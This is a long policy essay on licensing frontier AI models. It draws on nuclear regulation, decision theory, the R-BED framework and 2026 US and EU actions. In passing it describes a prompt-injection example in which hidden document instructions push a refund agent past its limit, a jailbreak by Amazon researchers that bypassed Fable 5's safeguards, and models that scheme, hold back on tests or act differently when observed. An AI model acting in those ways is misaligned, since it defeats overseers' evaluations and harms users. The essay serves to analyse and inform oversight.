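Probabilities were hard to estimate. In the late 1960s, General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so even their lowest estimate was about 40 billion times the company's.

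Part of the disagreement was about failures with a common cause. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a fire or a shared manufacturing defect also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, both fail about once in 900, and a third pump with the same weakness would hardly help. Three AI evaluations that all omit the hospital receptionist have the same problem.

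AEC staff adopted an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident, and one in 10 million for any single way it could happen. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such numbers. If they are rates per reactor per year, confirming the one-in-10-million goal by the rule of three would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident.

In 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how failures of valves, pumps and power supplies could combine. From these and data on each component, it estimated the risk of the whole plant. Critics found incomplete data and flawed calculations, and the NRC partially rejected the study in 1979. But the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year. The method was better at finding a plant's weaknesses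 than at proving how safe it was, and the same may well be true of early attempts to quantify an AI safety case.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* notes that the two events met the definition of a beyond-design-basis accident. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

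The NRC first responded with orders to existing plants, and NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned them into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Under eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, companies must assume that a natural disaster has already cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries away the plant's heat. They don't have to list every possible disaster, but they need equipment, trained staff and outside help to keep the fuel cool and the containment working. A separate part of the rule covers explosions or fires that destroy large areas of the plant.

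An AI regulator could take a similar approach to attacks that nobody has imagined, by requiring proof that the developer could cut off access within minutes and warn the hospitals if the hospital model turned out to be dangerous for any reason. Goemans and colleagues propose something close to this, relying on monitoring and emergency withdrawal to deal with new kinds of attack.

The nuclear version has its own gaps. Companies only have to protect the emergency equipment against natural disasters as large as those in the original design basis, so a much bigger flood might disable it too. The commissioners were divided over the rule. Plans for unlikely accidents are also easy to neglect. According to an NRC document, inspectors found in 2011 that some companies weren't giving adequate attention to their severe-accident guidelines, but the companies have since corrected this.

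### The reforms of 2026

Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, adds a third route to an NRC license and is open to reactors of any technology. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as optional and less prescriptive than the existing rules. Congress ordered such a framework in 2019, and the NRC finished more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

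Part 53 keeps the design basis. Its section headings, as listed in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53*, include safety criteria for design-basis accidents, separate criteria for other events, and defense in depth. Companies get more freedom in how they meet the criteria, but in return they have to develop their own robust risk models, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) stresses.

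The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely, in some circumstances, on design approvals and testing from the departments of Energy and War, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) reports. *Nuclear AI, Key to Implementing Part 53's Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Licensing* (2026), from the investment firm Nucleation Capital, describes a broader proposal to bring the same approach into the two older licensing routes.

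The NRC adopted Part 53, which sets goals and leaves the methods to the company, after half a century of prescribed assumptions, full-system experiments and arguments about fault trees. People who want flexible AI licensing may see it as an example to follow, but an AI regulator that began with flexible rules would be asking for risk models that developers don't yet have. It would also have no prescribed assumptions like those in Appendix K to use when a risk model was unconvincing.

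### Extrapolating from a test score

Nuclear engineers can use a small rig to learn about a large reactor because water, steam and hot metal obey the same physical laws in both. They measure temperature in the rig and use equations to predict it for the plant. No equation converts a score of 9 out of 50 into the chance that a novice breaks into a hospital network. A frontier model might also behave differently because it is being observed, whereas steam does not.

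Capability forecasting could supply part of what is missing. The AI Security Institute measured a steady rise in success with each doubling of the token budget, which is a simple law that testers can check. They might use it to forecast that the hospital model would solve about 14 of the 50 puzzles with four times the budget, record the forecast, and then run the test. If such forecasts came true for many models and budgets, a regulator would have some reason to trust the pattern a little beyond the tested range.

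However, the law covers only tokens. A forecast of this kind for GPT-4 Turbo, made with the old scaffold, would have missed the large improvement that came with a better scaffold. Even a perfect forecast of puzzle scores would not establish what those scores imply for hospitals. A nuclear engineer would want an experiment like LOFT to test that step.

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites was that kind of experiment for biology, and as with LOFT, the more realistic test gave the more reassuring result. But it was a single trial, whereas LOFT's researchers ran 44 experiments and could specify when their most reassuring finding would stop holding.

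A defender of AI licensing can fairly reply that this holds developers to a standard the AEC didn't meet. The AEC approved large reactors before anyone had tested emergency cooling in a realistic system, and its models had not predicted the blocked water. Its list of accidents was also incomplete. General Electric warned in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. Regulators who demand a complete list of dangers from an AI developer are asking for something no nuclear company has ever had.

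The reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks approval requires complete knowledge, but a weaker reason to approve models now. The AEC could compensate for what it didn't know with extra water, lower power and pessimistic assumptions because it mostly knew which changes made a reactor safer. The AEC was also partly lucky that the later experiments came out well.

Some of the ideas that writers on AI safety borrow from the nuclear industry transfer more easily than others. Buhl and colleagues borrow the safety case and the burden of proof, neither of which depends on a physical model. The reviewers of DeepMind's case cite failure targets from safety-critical industries. These are much harder to transfer, because without a validated model nobody can show that a developer has met one.

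Nuclear engineers have been reluctant to extrapolate from tests when the product is software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidance that capped the reliability anyone could claim for safety-critical software, however well it had done in tests. Frontier models are also software, and their developers understand them far less well than engineers understood those programs. A regulator following the British rule would cap how much safety a developer could claim from passed evaluations, and would require filters, monitoring or limits on access to provide the rest of the required safety.

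## How the cost of error and the power to withdraw approval affect the decision

Suppose two regulators agree that the hospital model has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous after passing its test, the figure worked out earlier for a test that catches 90% of dangerous models. Even if both understand the evidence, one may approve the model and the other refuse it because they disagree about how much harm a dangerous model would do, how much good the model would do, or how quickly they could take it off the market.

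### When a pass is good enough

A simple rule from decision theory brings these judgments together. Approval is justified if

probability of danger after the pass × loss if the model is dangerous < benefit of approval

The loss is the average harm that a dangerous model would cause if the regulator approved it. Only its size relative to the benefit of approval matters, so the benefit can be set to 1. A loss of 20 then means that the average harm is 20 times the benefit.

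With a loss of 20, a 2.6% chance of danger gives an expected loss of about 0.5, which is less than 1, so the regulator should approve. If the model could help someone disable hundreds of hospitals, the loss might be 1,000 and the expected loss about 26, so the regulator should refuse on the same test result. The highest acceptable probability of danger is 1 divided by the loss, which is 5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

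A better test is unlikely to reduce the probability that a passing model is dangerous to 0.1%. If experts initially put that probability at 20%, as before, the test would have to catch about 99.6% of dangerous models. To show that it does with 95% confidence, testers would need nearly 800 models known to be dangerous, compared with 29 to show that it catches 90%. For losses this large, the regulator needs other evidence or a way to reduce the loss.

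Some people treat the loss as infinite, for example because it includes human extinction. No probability of that loss above zero is then acceptable, and since no evidence brings the probability to zero, this reasoning would rule out approval based on evaluations, safeguards or anything else. It is therefore an argument against releasing such models at all, rather than for the trigger-only view in particular.

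A developer may also reach a different answer from the regulator because it doesn't bear all the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that ignores most of the harm to other people. If the total loss is 20 but the developer would suffer only 1 of it, then even with an 11.6% chance of danger the developer's expected loss is only about 0.12, and release looks like an easy decision. In the paper's model, taxes on harm don't fully fix this, because developers may sincerely expect less harm than the rest of society does and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

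### What the power to withdraw is worth

If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a model that passes still has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous. If approving a dangerous model causes a loss of 20, the expected loss is about 2.3, and the regulator should refuse. If the regulator could withdraw the model soon enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, the expected loss would fall to about 0.23, and it should approve, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

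| Chance of danger after the pass | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss | Expected loss if withdrawal prevents nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 20 | 0.5 (approve) | 0.05 (approve) |
| 2.6% | 1,000 | 26 (refuse) | 2.6 (refuse) |
| 11.6% | 20 | 2.3 (refuse) | 0.23 (approve) |
| 11.6% | 1,000 | 116 (refuse) | 11.6 (refuse) |

Preventing nine tenths of the harm is difficult because somebody has to notice the problem and act in time, and the action has to work. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, multiplies the probabilities of these three steps. In an invented example they are 70–90%, 60–80% and 60–80%, so the response has a 25–58% chance of success. If those figures applied to the hospital model in the third row, the expected loss would range from 1.7 down to just under 1, and the regulator could approve only at the most favorable end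 of that range.

Problems can take a long time to notice. Anthropic found out in August 2026 about a break-in from January. Harm can also happen quickly, so a regulator that takes a week to act would be too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known weakness in the core of Windows.

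A regulator with the power to withdraw a model may also not use it, because customers come to depend on the model and losing it would hurt them. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in August 2026 the British government was assessing what the country would lose without access to leading American models. A temporary US restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 had partly prompted the review. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases where the harm becomes clear only after an activity starts and undoing it is costly. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision. For an AI model that could do serious harm, such a commitment would remove most of the value of being able to withdraw approval. A regulator that keeps this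 power should still estimate how likely it is to withdraw a popular product.

A regulator need not use the same standard for approving a product as for withdrawing it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that can learn about a product both before and after its introduction. In this model, the best policy requires at least as much confidence to approve a product as to leave it on the market, because before approval the regulator can still choose to run more tests. So a regulator could, without contradicting itself, decline to approve a new AI model while leaving in use an older one with the same estimated risk.

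### Approving less than the developer asked for

A regulator that can't justify full approval may be able to justify a narrower one. It could approve only the uses and users that the tests covered, start with a small group, set an expiry date, require new tests after changes, or suspend access if monitoring finds a problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different kinds of release, such as gradual release or access through the developer's servers.

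Guerreiro and colleagues find that when the risk is uncertain enough, the best policy in their model has two stages. The regulator first limits the product to a test group, then uses the results to decide whether to approve it for everyone or withdraw it. They regard Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of the first stage.

Their model assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial can do only a little damage. This assumption fits a model that gives its users bad advice better than it fits the hospital model, where one attacker could do most of the harm and *who* gets access matters more than how many people do. Developers already seem to limit access on this basis. Axios reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep the unrestricted versions of their most capable hacking models for vetted users. The drawback, again, is that vetted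 users don't behave like attackers.

R-BED, published in November 2026, combines several of these conditions. It assesses a configured system, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Before testing, evaluators state specific claims about the system and set a threshold for each. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit is at or below the threshold. If the evidence is too weak to decide, the claim is "unresolved", which evaluators may not treat as safe.

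Srivastava's worked example is an imaginary customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 trials, instructions hidden in a document made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. Testers then forced 25 such attempts to see whether any would go through. None did, but the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, so the claim that it was below the 10% threshold stayed unresolved. The imaginary team added a separate authorization service that the model couldn't override. An independent reviewer then forced 60 more attempts. None went through, which lowered the highest plausible rate to 6%.

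This still wasn't enough for full approval, because nobody had evidence from realistic use that unauthorized refunds never go through. The agent got a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. Under the framework's rules, the 5% limit alone couldn't have justified the pilot, because it reduces the scale of the harm without blocking the way it happens. The authorization service had to block unauthorized refunds. The same rule would make sense for the hospital model, because a determined attacker would try to be among the 5% with access.

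Each approval in R-BED also expires. By default, it lasts at most 90 days for the pathways to harm that need the closest monitoring and at most 365 days for those that need the least. If evidence depends critically on the model, a small patch requires a review of the evidence, a minor update requires a retest, and a major update invalidates the evidence. Evidence that a change doesn't affect stays in force, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat every test after every update.

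These rules would be stricter than the original test of the hospital model. With the kind of confidence interval used in the refund example, a score of 9 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 31%, just above the threshold, so passing that test would not settle the claim. The longer test of 500 puzzles would support the claim.

In R-BED, Srivastava never accepts an irreversible harm just because its expected loss is small. Taken literally, this rule would block almost anything, including most medicines, since some patients will die of side effects. But expected loss is an average, which can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster, so R-BED also includes a check on whether an organization could withstand a severe but plausible scenario. A frontier regulator could use the same check and refuse a model that failed it, even if the model's expected loss was below 1.

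R-BED is also only a proposal, and its author writes that nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. It was designed for organizations that deploy a particular system, whereas a license for a general-purpose model would have to cover thousands of systems that customers build later. It does not yet limit how many small patches can accumulate before somebody has to retest the system.

### Released weights and internal use

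These conditions depend on the developer controlling who can use the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates customer-by-customer licensing, including the power to revoke access, as ready to use now, but such licensing works by restricting access through a platform. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model elsewhere, even after an expiry date has passed.

For a model with published weights, withdrawal therefore prevents almost none of the harm. In the example with an 11.6% chance of danger and a loss of 20, the expected loss rises from 0.23 back to 2.3. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly find that if a release can't be reversed, the two-stage policy is no longer possible in their model, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the product. A pass might therefore justify offering a model through the developer's servers but not publishing its weights. Publishing has benefits,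 such as letting outside researchers study the model, but to justify publishing in this example, they would have to make the release more than 2.3 times as valuable. Withdrawal also fails if the weights are stolen, so a license for a hosted model would need to cover security.

Harm can also start inside the company, before the developer applies for a license to release the model. In the text of the *Frontier Act* (2026) that Representative Trahan's office posted in July, one meaning of "deploy" is to make a model available to a third party. A license limited to this kind of deployment would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff used, for example to write code or run experiments.

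OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staged access worked here in that a small group found the problem first, but a regulator that only controlled public release would have had no role. To cover internal use, the regulator would need to require separate approval before staff could use the model, or at least regular reports. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring developers to publish risk reports every six months that also consider internal use.

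### If no result can permit release

Trigger-only rules can amount to a ban where models need a license. Lawmakers might soften this by requiring licenses only above a certain level of capability, but that level would then become a cap, because passing tests would never help developers get permission to release anything above it. A cap based on the computing power used in training would also slowly loosen, since developers may learn to train dangerous models with less.

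Even a temporary ban loses some benefits. Suppose the hospital model will be obsolete in a year, so that a six-month delay loses half its benefit. With a 2.6% chance of danger and a loss of 20, immediate approval has a net value of about 0.49. Waiting six months for a *perfect* test would also be worth about 0.49, because it would halve the benefit of the 97.4% of such models that are safe. Waiting for any real test would be worth less. If the loss is 1,000, immediate approval has a net value of about −25, and waiting is clearly better.

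Kahn quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as warning that a licensing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already regulates some aspects of AI more strictly than the United States does. This answers the concern about competition well but doesn't really deal with the queues, because an AI model, unlike a restaurant, can become obsolete while it waits for approval.

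Anthropic raised a version of the ban objection in June 2026, when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government directive. It believed the directive was based on one potential jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also claimed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the jailbreak had made possible.

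If that was true, withdrawing Anthropic's models removed less danger than it seemed to, because the loss in the rule should count only harm that approval adds. But regulators should be careful with this argument, because if every developer can point to the others, a regulator could approve them all one by one and never count the danger they create together. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it had added a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, so even a conditional return inconvenienced ordinary users.

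Supporters of the trigger-only view can reply that models that might do enormous harm should be banned, and the rule gives the same result when the loss is 1,000. But a ban would also cover every other model above the cap, including those with a loss of 20 and a good test result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a less drastic approach, in which a regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training when tests fail to show acceptable safety. A developer that was refused a license would then know what to do next, which it couldn't if no test result would ever count.

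### Approval that makes people careless

Approval can also increase the harm it is supposed to limit. A hospital might put off fixing its own network after hearing that regulators have approved a model. In the example with a 2.6% chance of danger, approval is justified at a loss of 20. But if such carelessness doubled the loss to 40, the expected loss would be slightly above 1, and the regulator would have been wrong to approve the model even though its test and its estimate of the danger were both right.

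A license that clearly states what testers didn't check might help, though people often remember only that a product passed. Refusing to issue licenses wouldn't remove the problem either. If models are legal by default and the government tests them, developers can tell customers that the government looked at a model and didn't stop it, which may reassure them as much as a license would.

Developers might also use a license to avoid liability. Henry and colleagues describe two US Supreme Court decisions on whether approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), approval protected the maker of a medical device from certain lawsuits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the court held that FDA approval of a drug and its label doesn't protect the manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. In Henry and colleagues' model, this protection makes sense only if a good product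 greatly benefits people other than the company that sells it, since the company might otherwise do too little research.

Frontier models may well have such benefits, but a developer that can't be sued has less reason to look for problems after approval, when the regulator most needs it to. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would give developers no immunity or presumption in their favor. This seems right for a license based on passing evaluations, because the developer knows more than the regulator about what the tests missed.

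### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Suppose the regulator knows only that the test catches between 50% and 90% of dangerous models. With a loss of 20, the expected loss after a pass is between 0.5 and 2.3, so the regulator can't use the rule to decide whether to approve. If the developer has the burden of proof, the regulator refuses, but if the regulator has it, the developer may release the model.

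There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model and the staff, it can choose to run a better test, and it keeps much of the profit while other people bear most of the risk. Limited liability shifts more of that risk to others, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns. But proof is expensive, which gives large companies an advantage. A regulator may also be too cautious, since people will blame it for an attack that used an approved model but may never notice the benefits lost when it refuses one.

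Proposals that sound similar can put the burden of proof on different parties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that governments should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high standards of safety, which seems to put the burden on the developer. But under one of the options in the framework that Anthropic published with the essay, the agency could act only on listed violations, including missing reports, an inadequate independent evaluation, or a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. If a proper evaluation was inconclusive, the model could stay on the market. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a system that would put a much heavier burden on developers, requiring them to make a safety case before development begins.

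Deadlines can also determine who bears the burden when an evaluation is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a framework that requires an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, but lets developers release a model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. A shortage of government testers would then favor developers. If models had to wait for the evaluation instead, the same shortage would create the queues that Sacks fears.

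A pessimist might agree that developers should bear the burden of proof and still expect the policy to fail, because developers may be unable to prove enough. For a very capable model, a strong safety case would have to address the risk that foreign spies steal the weights and the possibility that the model is scheming. Suppose favorable evidence lowered the probability of scheming to 3%, but the regulator's limit was 0.25%. The developer would need further evidence that cut the odds to about a twelfth. Passing the hospital test with 90% sensitivity wouldn't be enough, even if the model hadn't held back.

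If better evidence took years to produce, a company that waited alone would probably fall behind. Its managers might also think their rivals were more reckless and conclude that waiting would make everyone less safe. On this view, companies are unlikely to produce such safety cases in time or to stop without them.

Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, so companies will sometimes slow down. But Kahn reports that the pause lasted two weeks, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competitive pressure against a longer one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A two-week pause after an accident is weak evidence that a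 company would wait for years because it couldn't finish an argument.

The pessimist's case is mostly about what companies will do voluntarily. A licensing law would bind all the developers in a country, so none would fall behind the others by waiting, although foreign rivals could still catch up. The regulator would face a harder problem if no developer could get the risk below 0.25%, because it would have to either keep refusing everyone or accept a higher risk. It should decide which before the first application arrives, because it will be under much more pressure afterwards.

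## What governments now do with a passed evaluation

When a model passes an evaluation, a government can ignore the result, spare the developer further scrutiny, or allow the model's release. No federal statute in the United States requires a model to pass before release, but in the summer of 2026 the government held back models from two American companies, then allowed their release after tests and private talks. The European Union largely leaves the release decision to the developer. China requires companies to meet numerical pass marks before they offer a chatbot to the public, but its tests mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers.

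### A benchmark that decides which models get a review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, uses test results to decide which developers the government should look at. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber ability. Developers whose models score above it may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

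If the hospital model scored below the threshold, its developer could release it without review, so a pass here works as an exemption. If it scored above the threshold, the developer could offer it for review, but the order doesn't specify what reviewers should check or what happens if they find nothing wrong. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would also be exempt.

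The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. On paper, this is a mild rule under which an evaluation can only trigger a review, in a country where release is the default.

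### The controls on Fable and Mythos

The government departed from the order within ten days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use either model, inside the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users' access to both models.

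Lutnick gave the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models as the reason for the order, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis.

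Anthropic says the order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. To support its claim that other models could already do this, Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

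Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that CAISI, the department's AI testing center, was responsible for assessing models and that no other department had to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a new license requirement. Restricting a model therefore took less procedure than permitting one, which is roughly what someone with the trigger-only view would want.

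Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote in a June 26 letter that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios said it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

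On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he again cited an evaluation of diversion risks. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. None of these explanations, as reported, includes a test score or a threshold.

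The public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says that its new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the old safeguards had prompted the controls, so if CAISI did think they were that strong, the new filter can't fully explain why the government changed its mind. The 99% figure also describes only one technique, so it is weak evidence about whether the filter would block others.

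As far as outsiders can tell, the government based its decision on safeguards and on who would have access to Mythos 5. The case did not involve a passed capability evaluation, since Anthropic states that the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

The government acted before release in OpenAI's case. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

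OpenAI complied the next day, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. It also made something close to an inability argument. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the highest danger level in its policy. But it added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release with stronger safeguards.

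CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But two weeks earlier, another source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

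OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), cites the company's own evaluations and work with outside experts, including about 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated attempts to break the safeguards. It doesn't mention any government findings.

OpenAI's scores make it hard to claim that Sol simply passed. Sol solved 96.7% of a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, so a test like the one in the hospital example could no longer reassure anyone about it. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. The score was still rising with more time, so 33.7% is only a lower bound. These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim about Critical, which covers only complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help,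 but they show why the company needed safeguards as well.

CAISI may have had much better evidence from its own tests and its talks with OpenAI's staff. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the clearance was careful or negotiated.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process, and they finished it by early August. The threshold for coverage is classified. The rest of the framework isn't, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner discussed what outsiders didn't know about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

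Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, based on sources briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, a developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

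Testing a nearly finished model is sensible because results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. The limits on employees also address part of the danger from internal use.

The framework's treatment of open models is harder to defend. It excludes them and says that nothing in it should restrict an open model after release. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so a regulator would need the strongest evidence for open models before their release. Even if open models are less capable than the best closed ones, a capability threshold would already exempt the weaker ones while still covering any that caught up.

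The testers' independence also came into doubt in November. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If its staff answer to the people who negotiate with developers, outsiders have less reason to trust results they can't see.

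### Whether the United States now licenses models

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though none does alone. It contends that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so the program is voluntary in name only. It also points to a risk of favoritism, since an administration could secretly clear one company's model while holding up a competitor's.

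The administration says that companies cooperate by choice and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. In support of the first claim, OpenAI was already working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

When a congressman asked Kessler during his testimony whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's process. A company that hears this and has just watched a competitor lose its two best products for more than two weeks will probably not treat a request as optional. The critics are right about the practical effect, even if the White House is right that no law requires permission.

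Unlike ordinary licensing, the arrangement lacks a standard. The FDA has to find substantial evidence that a drug works, under a published definition. Nobody has published an equivalent for a frontier model, so a developer can't know what result would be good enough.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These protections would mainly help against unjustified restrictions, and wouldn't make officials explain why they let a dangerous model through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) comes closer to that problem when it argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions instead of verifiable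 evidence.

### Europe's acceptance decision

The European Union asks developers for the reasoning that the American clearances leave out. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

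Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer defines risk tiers in advance, at least partly in terms of what a model can do. It then evaluates the model and goes ahead only if it judges each systemic risk acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around.

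For the hospital model, the developer might set a tier at 15 of 50 puzzles. If the model scored 9, the developer would still have to explain why that margin is enough, given that a larger token budget could close it. The developer would put the explanation in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions that would make it invalid. The report would then contain most of what a safety case does, including something like a list of defeaters.

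The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. If the European Commission later finds the reasoning inadequate, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and impose fines. A pass therefore counts in favor of release in Europe, but the developer both makes the argument for release and decides whether it is good enough. Under the Code, each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with the same results could reach different answers without either breaking the rules.

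Passing can also reduce scrutiny. The Code normally expects independent outside evaluators to test a model. A developer can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. Part of the evidence is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the older model's. This comparison has a legal consequence, but it fails if the benchmarks are saturated, because a more capable model could then get the same score.

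The AI Act offers a larger exemption. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the developer may present evidence that its model doesn't. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply. A public authority can therefore accept an argument from inability, with the burden of proof on the developer. The exemption only removes duties, since the developer was already allowed to sell the model.

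### American states and Congress

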